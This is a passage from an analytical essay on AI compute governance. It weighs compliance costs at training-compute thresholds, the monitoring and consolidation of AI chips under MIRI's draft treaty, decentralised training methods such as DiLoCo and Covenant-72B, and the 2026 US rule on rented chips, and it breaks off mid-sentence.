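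They also doubt that a licence could be enforced for long. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44. Training Falcon, one of the most capable open language models when they wrote, took 384 chips and two months, which they estimated cost less than $1 million. They concede that requiring a licence only above a compute threshold might be more feasible, but think this would work for a few years at most before too many people could afford such models to police them all.

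This argument is in some tension with the one about concentration. If so many people will soon be able to train a given model that no government can stop them, the licensed companies' monopoly over models of that kind will not last either. Both arguments can hold if law-abiding companies stay out while others ignore the law, or if the government responds to falling costs with more and more surveillance. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that enforcement would require this growing surveillance, and call the measures "increasingly draconian".

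### Whether thresholds protect small developers

The usual reply to critics is that a high compute threshold exempts small developers altogether. This is true when legislatures set the threshold, but whether it stays true depends on how the cost of computing changes.

Heim and Pilz report in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI hardware doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Suppose a run at a compute threshold costs $100 million today. If that rate continues, the same run will cost $50 million in two years, $25 million in four and $12.5 million in six. If compliance costs stay at $5 million, they will rise from 5 per cent of the cost of the run to 40 per cent over those six years.

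Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many models compute thresholds would affect. It extrapolates the compute of the largest training run from trends in investment, hardware prices and the length of runs. It then counts how many models would pass each threshold, assuming that models other than the largest are spread out below it roughly as they have been since 2010. The first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. The median projection is about 30 models above that threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

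Epoch AI's projection for 2030 is 61 models above 10^26 FLOP if investment in the largest clusters levels off at about $30 billion, and 528 if AI investment booms and spreads among many developers. The count includes only "notable" models, such as highly cited ones or those that advance the state of the art, so it probably misses many that are far from the frontier. At 10^23 FLOP, for instance, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models but classed only 156 as notable. On the other hand, one developer may produce several of the models counted. Even so, in the median scenario only 11 of the notable models released in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Many of the models above 10^26 FLOP would therefore be well behind the frontier, and some of their developers might be small. Epoch AI concludes that regulators would have to handle many models or raise the threshold over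 time.

Better algorithms have a less certain effect. Heim and Pilz report that the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. A developer that only wants to match an existing model therefore needs fewer FLOP and may stay under the threshold. But a developer can also use the improvement to train a better model with the same compute. If that makes large runs more profitable, more companies will pay for them and cross the threshold.

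Falling prices let more developers reach a given level of performance, which Heim and Pilz call the access effect. The biggest investors also get more for their money and so tend to stay ahead, which Heim and Pilz call the performance effect. This limits how much an exemption can help competition. It protects companies well behind the leaders, but a company that wants to challenge them has to train at their scale and take on all the same duties. With a budget in the billions, it can afford to comply. Compliance is hardest for a developer whose budget is still small but whose training now exceeds the threshold because prices have fallen.

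Legislatures can fix this by updating the threshold, as the EU's law requires, or by adding a test of cost or revenue, as in the American state laws. A cost test works in the opposite direction from a fixed FLOP threshold because it exempts more runs of a given size as computing gets cheaper. The reply to the critics is therefore sound if the law is kept up to date, but it gets weaker every year if the threshold is fixed and there is no cost or revenue test.

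Open-weight developers may have a different problem, because no amount of money would let them fulfil some duties. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it cannot withdraw them, see what people do with their copies or stop anyone from removing a safeguard. If a law required it to ensure that nobody could misuse the model, it would have to stop publishing. Howard argues that any safety standard for the model itself amounts to such a requirement. That seems too strong, because a law can require a developer to test a model and report the results without requiring a guarantee. Other duties, such as reducing risks or reporting serious incidents, fall between these two and are easier to carry out when every user goes through the developer's own servers. How much they burden open-weight developers depends on what regulators accept as a reasonable effort.

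Such a rule could also harm companies that never come near the threshold. Heim and Pilz point out that when a leading developer releases its parameters, others no longer need to make the same investment in compute. A startup that tunes an open-weight model to read medical records has no reporting duty, but its business depends on a larger developer's freedom to publish. If a safety standard ended open releases above 10^26 FLOP, the startup would have to rent access from one of the large companies or make do with an older model, even if small developers were exempt from the standard.

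### What compliance costs did in other industries

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law enforced from 25 May 2018, is the best-measured example of a compliance duty that affected market concentration. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, hosting, visitor statistics and social-media tools. A visitor's browser contacts the servers of each vendor a website uses, so outsiders can see which vendors the site has chosen. The researchers repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, through a connection that appeared to be in France.

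One week later, websites had 15 per cent fewer links to vendors. They were more likely to keep the leading vendors than the small ones, and the vendor market became 17 per cent more concentrated. Much of this increase came from Google and Facebook gaining relative share. Advertising changed most, with a 24 per cent fall in links and a 25.3 per cent rise in concentration. By the end of the year, both measures had returned to their earlier levels for the whole market, but advertising was still 6.3 per cent more concentrated than before the law.

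The law's effect may have worn off in seven months only because websites saw that nothing happened to those that went back to their old vendors. European regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. The effect lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, which fits this explanation. Websites had also been adding vendors for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group to show what would have happened without the law, so they put most weight on the short-run figures. Three-quarters of the drop came within two days of the deadline, so a general trend is an unlikely cause.

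The study is often relevant to arguments about fixed costs, but it suggests a different mechanism. Customers dropped small vendors, perhaps because they thought a large vendor had a better product or was legally safer. Similarly, a hospital buying an AI model might prefer one from a company with a large compliance department, even if the law exempts the smaller competitor. The exemption itself might worry the hospital, because the small company would have no safety report to show. A high threshold would not prevent that kind of concentration, but a voluntary standard that small developers could afford might.

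Websites with a small share of European visitors cut more vendors than those with a large share. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this is because the fines depend on a company's worldwide revenue, so a site with few European visitors risked a large fine for little business. An AI developer with few European customers might decide not to offer its model in Europe for the same reason. Europeans would then have fewer suppliers, although the number of developers worldwide would be the same.

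The comparison is weak in other respects. The GDPR covered businesses of all sizes, while the compute thresholds cover very few developers. The GDPR also restricted the vendors' main activity, processing personal data, whereas a duty to report a training run does not restrict the training itself. A reporting duty alone should therefore have a smaller effect.

Banking provides evidence about the fixed cost itself. Siems, the chief economist of the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, an association of American state regulators, analysed its annual surveys of community banks from 2015 to 2024. Each year between 370 and 606 banks estimated the share of their spending in several categories that went on compliance. Compliance accounted for between 11.0 and 15.5 per cent of personnel costs in the smallest quarter of banks, depending on the year, and between 5.6 and 9.6 per cent in the largest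 quarter. The difference was statistically significant in all ten years. The smaller banks also reported heavier burdens for data processing, accounting and consulting, but not consistently for legal costs.

These figures show that compliance weighs more heavily on small banks, but by less than a fixed cost would imply. In 2024 the smallest quarter of banks had assets below $188 million, and the largest quarter had assets above $922 million. If compliance cost every bank the same amount, and personnel costs rose in line with assets, the burden on the smallest quarter would be at least about five times as heavy as on the largest. It was roughly twice as heavy, so a good part of the cost must grow with the bank. The St. Louis Fed's earlier *Scale Matters* found a similar pattern. In 2014, banks with assets below $100 million spent 8.7 per cent of their noninterest expenses on compliance, three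 times the 2.9 per cent spent by banks with $1 billion to $10 billion, which had at least ten times the assets.

The study does not test whether compliance forced any bank to close or merge. The number of American banks fell by 27 per cent over the same period, from 5,338 to 3,914, but CSBS's *Too Small to Scale*, a summary of the research, says that regulation is "not the only culprit". The study's cost figures are the banks' own estimates, from about a tenth of all banks, and bankers who resent regulation may be more likely to reply and to estimate high. The survey could also understate the burden, because it excludes banks that had already closed under it.

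The burden also depends on what the law requires. Siems describes a study by Cyree (2016) of American bank holding companies with less than $5 billion in assets, covering 1991 to 2014 and three laws that added to banks' duties. Cyree found little sign of extra burden after a deposit-insurance reform, modest cost increases after the PATRIOT Act and substantial ones after the Dodd–Frank Act, when small banks hired more staff and their profitability fell. This suggests that requiring AI developers to file a short notice about a training run could have quite different consequences from requiring a full programme of tests and audits, even with the same threshold.

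AI developers vary in size much more than community banks do, so any fixed compliance cost would burden them more unequally. It would take up twenty times as large a share of a $100 million training budget as of a $2 billion one. But small developers, unlike small banks, can avoid most of these duties by staying below a threshold. The banking evidence therefore applies mainly to developers that are covered but far from the frontier.

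### What AI safety rules would cost

The few estimates for AI itself are informal. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimates the cost of testing under laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which require the largest companies to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and report what they find. He puts the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that do similar tests, at $5 million and $15 million, and allows $25 million for a company because companies pay higher salaries. He guessed that training GPT-6, then still to come, would cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so the tests would add 0.1 per cent or less.

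People at AI companies told Alexander that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, about 1 per cent. He expects that the next round of rules, with outside audits and checks on chip locations, might add another 1 per cent. His estimate does not include anything as extensive as Plan A's chip rules.

*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply on the blog Strange Loop Canon, accepts much of this but argues that direct spending is the wrong thing to measure, because safety work is never separate from the rest of a company. Engineers wait for approvals, change their plans and avoid projects that would need a review, and this "coordination friction" slows everything down. Facebook's legal department, for example, has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent, but according to the reply it puts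 a far greater strain on the business than that share. The reply also suggests that rules accumulate over time and may put off talented recruits.

Alexander's figure of 1 per cent already includes an allowance for delay, which partly answers the objection. The two sides still disagree about whether delay sets a company back by a fixed amount or slows each round of improvement, so that the company falls further behind every year. Neither side has measured this. The Facebook example shows that a department's share of the staff may understate its influence, but not by how much. The example also leaves out the lawsuits and fines that the lawyers prevented, as partly conceded in the reply.

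Both essays are about competition between the United States and China, and so about the biggest developers. If a smaller developer had to do the same $25 million of testing for a $100 million training run, that would add 25 per cent to the cost of the run, before counting any delay. The low estimates therefore support applying the full set of duties only to large companies, as SB 53 and the RAISE Act do.

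Delay could favour either small or large developers. A startup with $60 million that spends $5 million a month would lose as much from a one-month delay as the year's compliance costs in the earlier example. It has no other products to sell in the meantime, while a large company has revenue from its existing models. But approvals probably take longer in a company with many departments than in one where thirty people share an office. A notice like the European one causes almost no delay. Tests before release cause more, and a licence would cause the most because the schedule would also depend on the regulator.

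### Compute data and competition policy

The economist Diane Coyle, a co-author of Sastry and colleagues' paper, argues that monitoring could work against concentration, because data on compute would help competition authorities check the largest firms. Heim and colleagues suggest combined figures on who uses cloud computing for the same purpose. Before an authority can act against a dominant company, it has to show that the company is dominant, which is surprisingly difficult for AI computing.

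The estimates at the start of this section depend on company announcements, financial reports and analysts' guesses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a significant minority of the world's computing power to "other" owners, leaves out smuggled chips and does not break its figures down by location. Google does not disclose how it divides its chips between its own AI laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers. A competition authority would most want to know that division, because Google both supplies computing power to Anthropic and competes with it. If chips were scarce and Google gave its own laboratory priority, a rival could suffer without any public sign of it.

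The records that cloud providers would keep under a know-your-customer rule would be the most useful for finding out whether smaller developers are being driven out. A chip register would not show this, and reports above a compute threshold would miss a startup that asked for capacity and was refused. The cloud records would be especially useful if they included prices and waiting times, but a safety regulator would have no reason to collect those. The law would also have to let the safety regulator pass the data on.

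If such data were shared too widely, each of the five large developers could see how much computing power the others had, which would make it easier for them to avoid competing hard. Heim and colleagues propose anonymous totals, but with so few large users, a company could subtract its own use from the total and make a fair guess at the others' use. A competition authority would need figures for each company and would have to keep them from that company's rivals.

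## Whether monitoring requires chips to be kept in fewer places

Inspectors have practical reasons to want AI chips in a few large sites. Part of the cost of monitoring a site is the same whatever its size, because someone has to find the building, install cameras and sensors, arrange access and travel there. If this fixed cost were $1 million a year per site, the total for 100,000 chips would be $50 million a year across 50 sites, but $5 million across 5.

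Small sites are also harder to find. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and think that clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw 7 megawatts before cooling, and satellite images can show the substation that supplies them. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts and could fit in a back room. To find clusters that small, authorities would depend on sales records, compulsory declarations, interviews with technicians and tips from insiders.

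Most of the world's AI computing power is already in relatively few large data centres, as Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*. The dispute is therefore mainly about smaller clusters and how widely future chips will spread.

### From reporting a run to proving that none exists

How much the number of sites matters depends on what the monitoring has to establish. A developer that must report a large run can add up its operations across fifty sites almost as easily as across five, and a chip register can easily list them all. But checking what the chips are computing requires equipment or inspectors at each site, so it costs more when there are more sites.

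The most demanding task is to show that no undeclared training run exists anywhere. An authority then has to account for nearly all chips, including those whose owners have declared nothing. Scher and colleagues stress that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. If the world has about 20 million H100-equivalents and inspectors miss 1 per cent, the 200,000 they miss are enough for a run above 10^26 FLOP. Barnett accepts that comprehensive monitoring of training may be of little use to governments that accept much less assurance, such as those that rely on legal liability or on companies' own safety reports.

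The size of the forbidden or reportable run matters too, because a smaller run needs fewer chips. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 does about 9.9 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The figures in the table are based on that rate and a 90-day run.

| Training compute | H100 chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP, the revoked American reporting threshold | about 13,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold | about 1,300 |
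| 10^24 FLOP, above which Scher and colleagues would ban training | about 130 |
| 10^22 FLOP, above which they would require approval | 1 or 2 |

The assumed speed is generous, and under Heim and colleagues' more cautious assumptions the first figure is around 60,000. Either way, a threshold a hundred times lower covers clusters a hundred times smaller. An authority concerned only with runs of 10^26 can therefore ignore most of the hard-to-find sites that it would have to look for to rule out runs of 10^24.

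### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and his co-authors, like Barnett, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation. They think that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task, could cause human extinction if anyone builds it before researchers know how to control it. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China. They say the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist today, but the draft is still the most useful text for this question because it describes in detail what the strictest kind of monitoring would involve.

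The treaty covers any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity if the chips are in the same place or networked fast enough to work together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many, but three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit. At the assumed speed, 16 chips reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. An owner who stays within the limit could therefore do a small run quickly, but a forbidden run would take too long to be practical.

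Each government would have 120 days to locate these clusters, register them and bring them into declared facilities. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and would be updated at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would first have to give 14 days' notice and get approval from the treaty's technical body. Under the appendix on finding chips, clusters above 10,000 chips would be monitored on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but the smallest could take about two years, much longer than the article's 120 days.

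Large data centres could mostly stay where they are and remain in private hands, if inspectors can secure and monitor them. Clusters below 1,000 chips would move into shared facilities, and their owners could still use them remotely for permitted work. A university department with 24 H100s, for example, would have to send its servers away and log in over the network. The burden of moving would fall almost entirely on small owners, but Scher and colleagues do not consider it onerous, because customers of cloud companies already work this way. The technical body could also order a country to consolidate further if there were too many sites to monitor.

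Inspectors would be at the declared facilities continuously. They would use tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and have the option of re-running declared work to check whether the results match. If these methods could not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. For suspected undeclared sites, the draft allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours, but the United States and China must both agree to each one.

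The treaty lets developers train models freely below 10^22 FLOP, requires written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors between 10^22 and 10^24, and bans training above 10^24. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and would have been illegal. The treaty also bans further training that uses more than 10^23 FLOP on existing models.

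It would also ban or control research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, research into better AI chips, and distributed or decentralised training methods that could work outside monitored facilities.

### Which provisions serve monitoring

The register and the inspections would help enforce almost any rule about training, including a mild one. The bands are the prohibition itself, and most of the research limits follow from it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 16 chips today would take about 5 next year and fewer than 2 the year after. To maintain a ban on models of that ability, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues call this morally undesirable and prefer to stop the research that lowers the compute needed. A government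 that only collects reports does not have to do either, because it can tolerate missing some models.

Scher and colleagues want chips consolidated in declared facilities partly so that inspectors can see what the chips are doing. They also want to prevent "breakout", an attempt to build superintelligence before anyone can intervene, and chips are easier to disable when they are kept together. This second reason is unrelated to collecting information. A government with perfect records of 50 sites could still prefer 5 because it might one day want to shut them down.

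Even the first reason may be temporary. Scher and colleagues concede that centralising the chips "might not be strictly necessary" if there were other ways to monitor them. With today's chips, the only other feasible option they see is to destroy the stockpiles. They expect the technology for trustworthy remote monitoring to take two to five years to develop. Producing new chips with it would then take more time, while retrofitting existing chips would take one to two years. If Scher and colleagues, whose plan is the strictest, think consolidation depends on the state of chip security, it is hard to maintain that monitoring itself requires it.

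The treaty would leave no frontier developers, so it wouldn't centralise development in the sense used here. However, one possible condition for lifting the ban is a "globally-monitored AI development project", in the singular. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse centralised infrastructure, monitored training and the tracking of researchers for authoritarian ends. They reply that superintelligence built by a private company would put far more power in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. This comparison will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is a realistic prospect.

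### What changes when twenty owners share five sites

Suppose 20 owners of equal size keep a total of 100,000 chips at 50 equal sites, and a law requires them to move all the chips to 5 sites.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 50 | 5 |
| Owners | 20 | 20 |
| Chips per site | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Chips per owner | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of all chips at one site | 2% | 20% |

The number of sites falls by 90 per cent, but the number of owners stays the same. Each owner can still train whatever it could before, so physical consolidation has not concentrated the market or merged the developers. It has, however, weakened the owners' position in several ways.

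A chip owner that moves from its own building to a shared site depends on the site's operator for power, repairs, physical access and price. If five independent companies run the sites, an unhappy owner can threaten to switch to another operator, although it may need permission to move its chips. It loses that bargaining power if one company runs all five. The owner is in an even worse position if the operator also trains models and competes with its tenants. A law could limit this risk by requiring equal terms for all tenants or by barring developers from operating the sites.

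The chips are also easier to seize. A government, court or army that seizes one site now gets 20 per cent of the chips instead of 2 per cent, and a fire or power failure there affects ten times as many chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government might consolidate the chips under its constitutional power to take private property for public use, with compensation. An owner who has already had to move chips by government order has some reason to fear a second order.

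Consolidating chips across borders also changes which governments have jurisdiction over them. If the 50 sites were in twelve countries and the 5 are in two, ten governments have lost jurisdiction over chips that their own companies own. The MIRI draft avoids this by having each country consolidate the chips within its borders. It also describes a stronger variant, in which countries put key infrastructure in third countries that could confiscate or destroy it if the owner's government left the treaty. Even under the main draft, a country that withdrew would have to hand over its covered clusters or make them permanently unusable.

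The number of owners may not stay at 20 either. Scher and colleagues would let governments buy chips from owners who did not want to move them. If 12 of the 20 sold, 8 private owners would remain and a government would hold 60 per cent of the chips. Buying chips is a separate decision from monitoring them, though consolidation would have given the owners a reason to sell.

Barnett's advice for the present goes further. He wants governments to limit direct sales of chips to small buyers and promote remote access through the cloud, so that chips remain in a small number of large, trackable data centres. Small developers could still train models, but only on rented chips. Five American companies already own most of the world's AI computing power, so this would strengthen their position as suppliers. It is the clearest case of a policy that would both make monitoring easier and make the market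 more concentrated. Barnett recommends it to keep open the option of restraining AI development later. A government that wanted only reports of large training runs would not need it.

### One developer in many places, or many developers

Inspectors would prefer fewer sites, but some developers are spreading their training across more of them. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, classify training runs by the number of parties and the number of places involved. One company trained Grok 3 in one place. GPT-4.5 also had a single developer but was trained in several places, which is called distributed training. Many contributors in many places trained INTELLECT-1 together over the internet, which is called decentralised training.

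They give no example of many parties in one place. The 20 owners sharing 5 sites would come close. Chips from several owners would sit side by side, where short, fast cables could connect them. Consolidation might therefore make it easier for small owners to train a model together, provided the rules let them connect their machines.

Large companies distribute training because it is hard to get enough power for the largest runs at one location. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reported training a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

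Distributed training makes little difference to a government that monitors companies. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, which calls distributed training "decentralized", reports that Heim and Pilz consider the fears about monitoring overstated, because only around a dozen companies own data centres that could supply a frontier run, even across several locations. A government can follow those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up.

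An authority can monitor chips spread across many sites if it only has to deal with a few companies. But this gives the authority a reason to accept a concentrated market, which would be a problem if the same officials also advised on competition policy.

### How low-communication training works

To spread training over many chips, developers usually give each group of chips a copy of the model and its own share of the data. After every batch, the groups exchange their proposed adjustments to keep the copies identical. This is fast inside a data centre. Over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second, one exchange for a model of 671 billion parameters would take about eight days and the whole training about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

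Low-communication methods make the exchanges rarer and smaller. In DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, each participant trains its own copy on many batches before it communicates. The participants then combine their results:

new shared parameters = old shared parameters + s × average change,

where each participant's change is the difference between its own copy and the old shared parameters, and s is a step size. If s is 1, the new model is simply the average of the copies. Everyone starts the next round from there.

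Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run that used 30 batches per round and also compressed the changes. From each block of 4,096 numbers, a participant sent only the 64 largest, with 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. The saving is

(4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146.

The participant recorded what it had left out and added most of it to the next round's changes, so small adjustments were delayed but not lost. With 20 participants, each round took 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication.

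The averaging makes the model somewhat worse, because the copies diverge between exchanges. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one participant to eight had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

### The largest decentralised runs

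Participants trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. This took roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming 6 FLOP per parameter per token. At least 70 participants contributed over the course of the run, with an average of 16.9 in each round. They could join and leave without permission, whereas the organisers of INTELLECT-1 approved participants in advance.

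On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent, slightly more than LLaMA-2-70B's 65.6 per cent. Meta trained LLaMA-2-70B in an ordinary cluster and released it in 2023. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6 per cent and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3 per cent. Lidin and colleagues note that the models differ in data and training methods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that participants scattered over the internet can now match what a large company did about three years earlier.

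Other projects dispute the record. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, an article on a cryptocurrency news site, calls Orion-100B the largest decentralised run ever announced. Macrocosmos trained the 100-billion-parameter model on 48 A100 chips in five American data centres, at roughly 65 per cent of the speed of centralised training. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so the 48 chips amounted to about 16 H100-equivalents. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, they would have had to run for about a year to match the compute used to train Covenant-72B. Orion-100B is probably larger than Covenant-72B only in its number of parameters. Another company, 0G, claims 107 billion parameters for its own training framework.

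The table compares these amounts of compute with the thresholds and with a frontier model.

| Run or threshold | Training compute in FLOP |
|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Ban in the MIRI draft | 10^24 |
| European threshold | 10^25 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | several times 10^26 |

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs used about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4, and Covenant-72B does not change that. Epoch AI also found that decentralised runs had been growing 20-fold a year and frontier runs 5-fold. If both rates held, the gap would shrink by a factor of 4 a year and close in five years or a little more.

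Epoch AI doubts this will happen within the decade, because the projects would have to gather an enormous amount of hardware. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have done a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A network with as much investment as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP, but volunteers would be unlikely to supply that much hardware for free. Kryś and colleagues point out that large companies can also adopt any improvement the decentralised projects make.

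The projects differ in how easy they are to join. Participants in Covenant-72B needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. *Orion-100B*, Macrocosmos' account of its own rival run, puts the cost of that at about $50 an hour and says that almost nobody could join. One remedy is to divide the model among the participants, so that none has to hold all of it. Pluralis, which works on such methods, trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer-grade chips. That is many more machines than Covenant-72B used, for a model about a tenth of the size.

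### Whether monitoring would discourage decentralised training

Developers of decentralised training often present it as a remedy for concentrated power. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) points to the properties that make compute easy to govern and says that a decentralised protocol "attacks this bottleneck directly". If monitoring suppressed this kind of training, it would favour centralisation even if it closed no companies.

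Reporting thresholds do not currently suppress decentralised training. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the compute at which the European presumption begins. A run on the scale of Folding@home would exceed that threshold, and someone would then have to file the notice. For Covenant-72B, the obvious candidate would have been Covenant AI, the company that organised the run, in which a program called a validator scored contributions and selected which to include. Kryś and colleagues say that no project is yet fully decentralised, but that some aim to be. If a run had no organiser, a reporting law would have no one to apply to.

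Identity checks would cause more trouble. A chip register would probably include participants with eight B200s, and registration would end the anonymity an open network offers. This need not stop them from taking part, but some might leave out of concern for privacy or fear of liability for a model they only helped to train.

The MIRI draft, by contrast, would suppress decentralised training almost completely. Each participant in Covenant-72B would have exceeded the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, because a B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100. The run would also have needed approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and further work on such methods could count as restricted research. Scher and colleagues restrict research partly because of the ban on superintelligence and partly to prevent it from undermining verification. Barnett likewise says progress in distributed training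 is one way governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. One response he considers is a lower size limit for unmonitored clusters, though he says this would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

This is the critics' best evidence on the location of chips. A government that must prove that nobody is secretly training a large model has a reason to hold back the least centralised form of development. The conflict comes from the level of proof required, and would remain even if the treaty banned only one dangerous kind of model and left forty developers free to train the rest.

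Milton Mueller, a sceptic whom Ansari quotes, argues more generally that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. His argument works against any attempt to govern all AI computing, but it is weaker against a duty that begins at 10^26 FLOP, because low-communication methods let the chips be spread across more places without reducing the number needed. However, Ansari warns that physical detection of frontier runs could become unreliable within a decade if these methods continue to scale.

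Reinforcement learning could bring that forward. In this stage of training, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. The attempts need little communication, so machines that are far apart can run them. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, used more than 800 machines in this way for INTELLECT-2. Kryś and colleagues mention tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they are unsure whether decentralisation was the cause.

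Some people who see value in decentralised training also support oversight. Kryś and colleagues think decentralised training could reduce harmful concentrations of power and let people contribute private data without handing it over. They take no position on whether it is good overall, and propose judging it by its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds beyond that posed by existing models. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and defences improve in time. They also want faster work on know-your-customer checks and workload monitoring.

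The developers accept a good deal of checking, although its purpose is to protect the run from its participants. In Covenant-72B, the validator tested samples of the contributions to see whether they improved the model, and gave a negative score to participants who seemed not to have trained on their assigned data. The records are on a public blockchain, which Lidin and colleagues used to count the participants. Anyone can also download and test versions of the model saved at several stages of its training. None of this lets anyone stop the finished model. Kryś and colleagues say the community recognises this problem but has not solved it.

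Requiring the organiser to report the size of such a run would fit these practices well, since most of the information is already public. Requiring the organiser to verify every participant's identity would be harder to accept, because Lidin and colleagues designed the system to let strangers join without approval.

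## When monitoring becomes control over who may train

An organiser who has to check identities can also turn people away, and a government can tell the organiser whom to turn away. There are several separate powers between requiring reports of training runs and choosing who may train, and a legislature can grant any one of them without the others.

### The steps from observation to control

| Step | What the authority gains | Who loses a decision |
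|---|---|---|
| Report | A legal right to information, with a penalty for withholding it | Developers can no longer keep a large run secret |
| Inspect | A right to enter sites, take measurements and question staff | Owners can no longer choose who sees inside their data centres |
| Attach conditions | A right to set tests and safeguards that every developer must meet | Developers can no longer choose their own precautions |
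| Require a licence | A right to refuse | Developers can no longer decide whether to train |
| Stop a run | An order, or a switch in the hardware, that ends work already under way | Developers can no longer decide whether to finish, nor cloud providers whom to keep serving |
| Allocate chips | A right to divide the supply among buyers | Chip sellers can no longer choose their customers, nor developers the size of their runs |

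Under the first three steps, a developer that meets the published conditions can go ahead whatever the authority thinks of it. The licence changes this. If the authority can refuse a developer that has met every condition in the law, it decides who develops AI, and it also decides where if its decision depends on the data centre's location.

Whether a law is called a licensing law is a poor guide to whether it gives an office control over who may train. An office must issue a driving licence to anyone who passes the test, and a legislature could license AI developers in the same way. A law that never mentions licences could still forbid training until an office is "satisfied" with the developer's precautions. Because the office alone decides whether it is satisfied, it can refuse anyone.

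Governments don't have to take the steps in order. The United States has had no federal requirement to report training runs since January 2025. Yet in 2026 the federal government required licences for rented computing power, set a ratio for dividing chips between American and Chinese buyers, and suspended access to two finished models.

### The American rule on rented chips

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the restriction to chips shipped anywhere in the world "for an entity" with headquarters in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule left unclear whether it covered a Chinese company that only rented chips in another country. Data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours then filled with chips that Chinese companies could rent but not buy. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese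 technology, estimates that by November 2026 rented chips abroad made up about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of what it could use to train the most advanced models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is the American government's response. The Bureau, the office in the Department of Commerce that runs export controls, states its aim openly. It wants to undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. (The official text calls AI "Super Intelligence", as a recent executive order requires.)

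The rule concerns companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists these countries, which include China, Iran and North Korea. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre gives such a company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or will do so. The unit combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic:

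total processing performance = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number.

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which comes to about 15,800 units. The trigger is therefore

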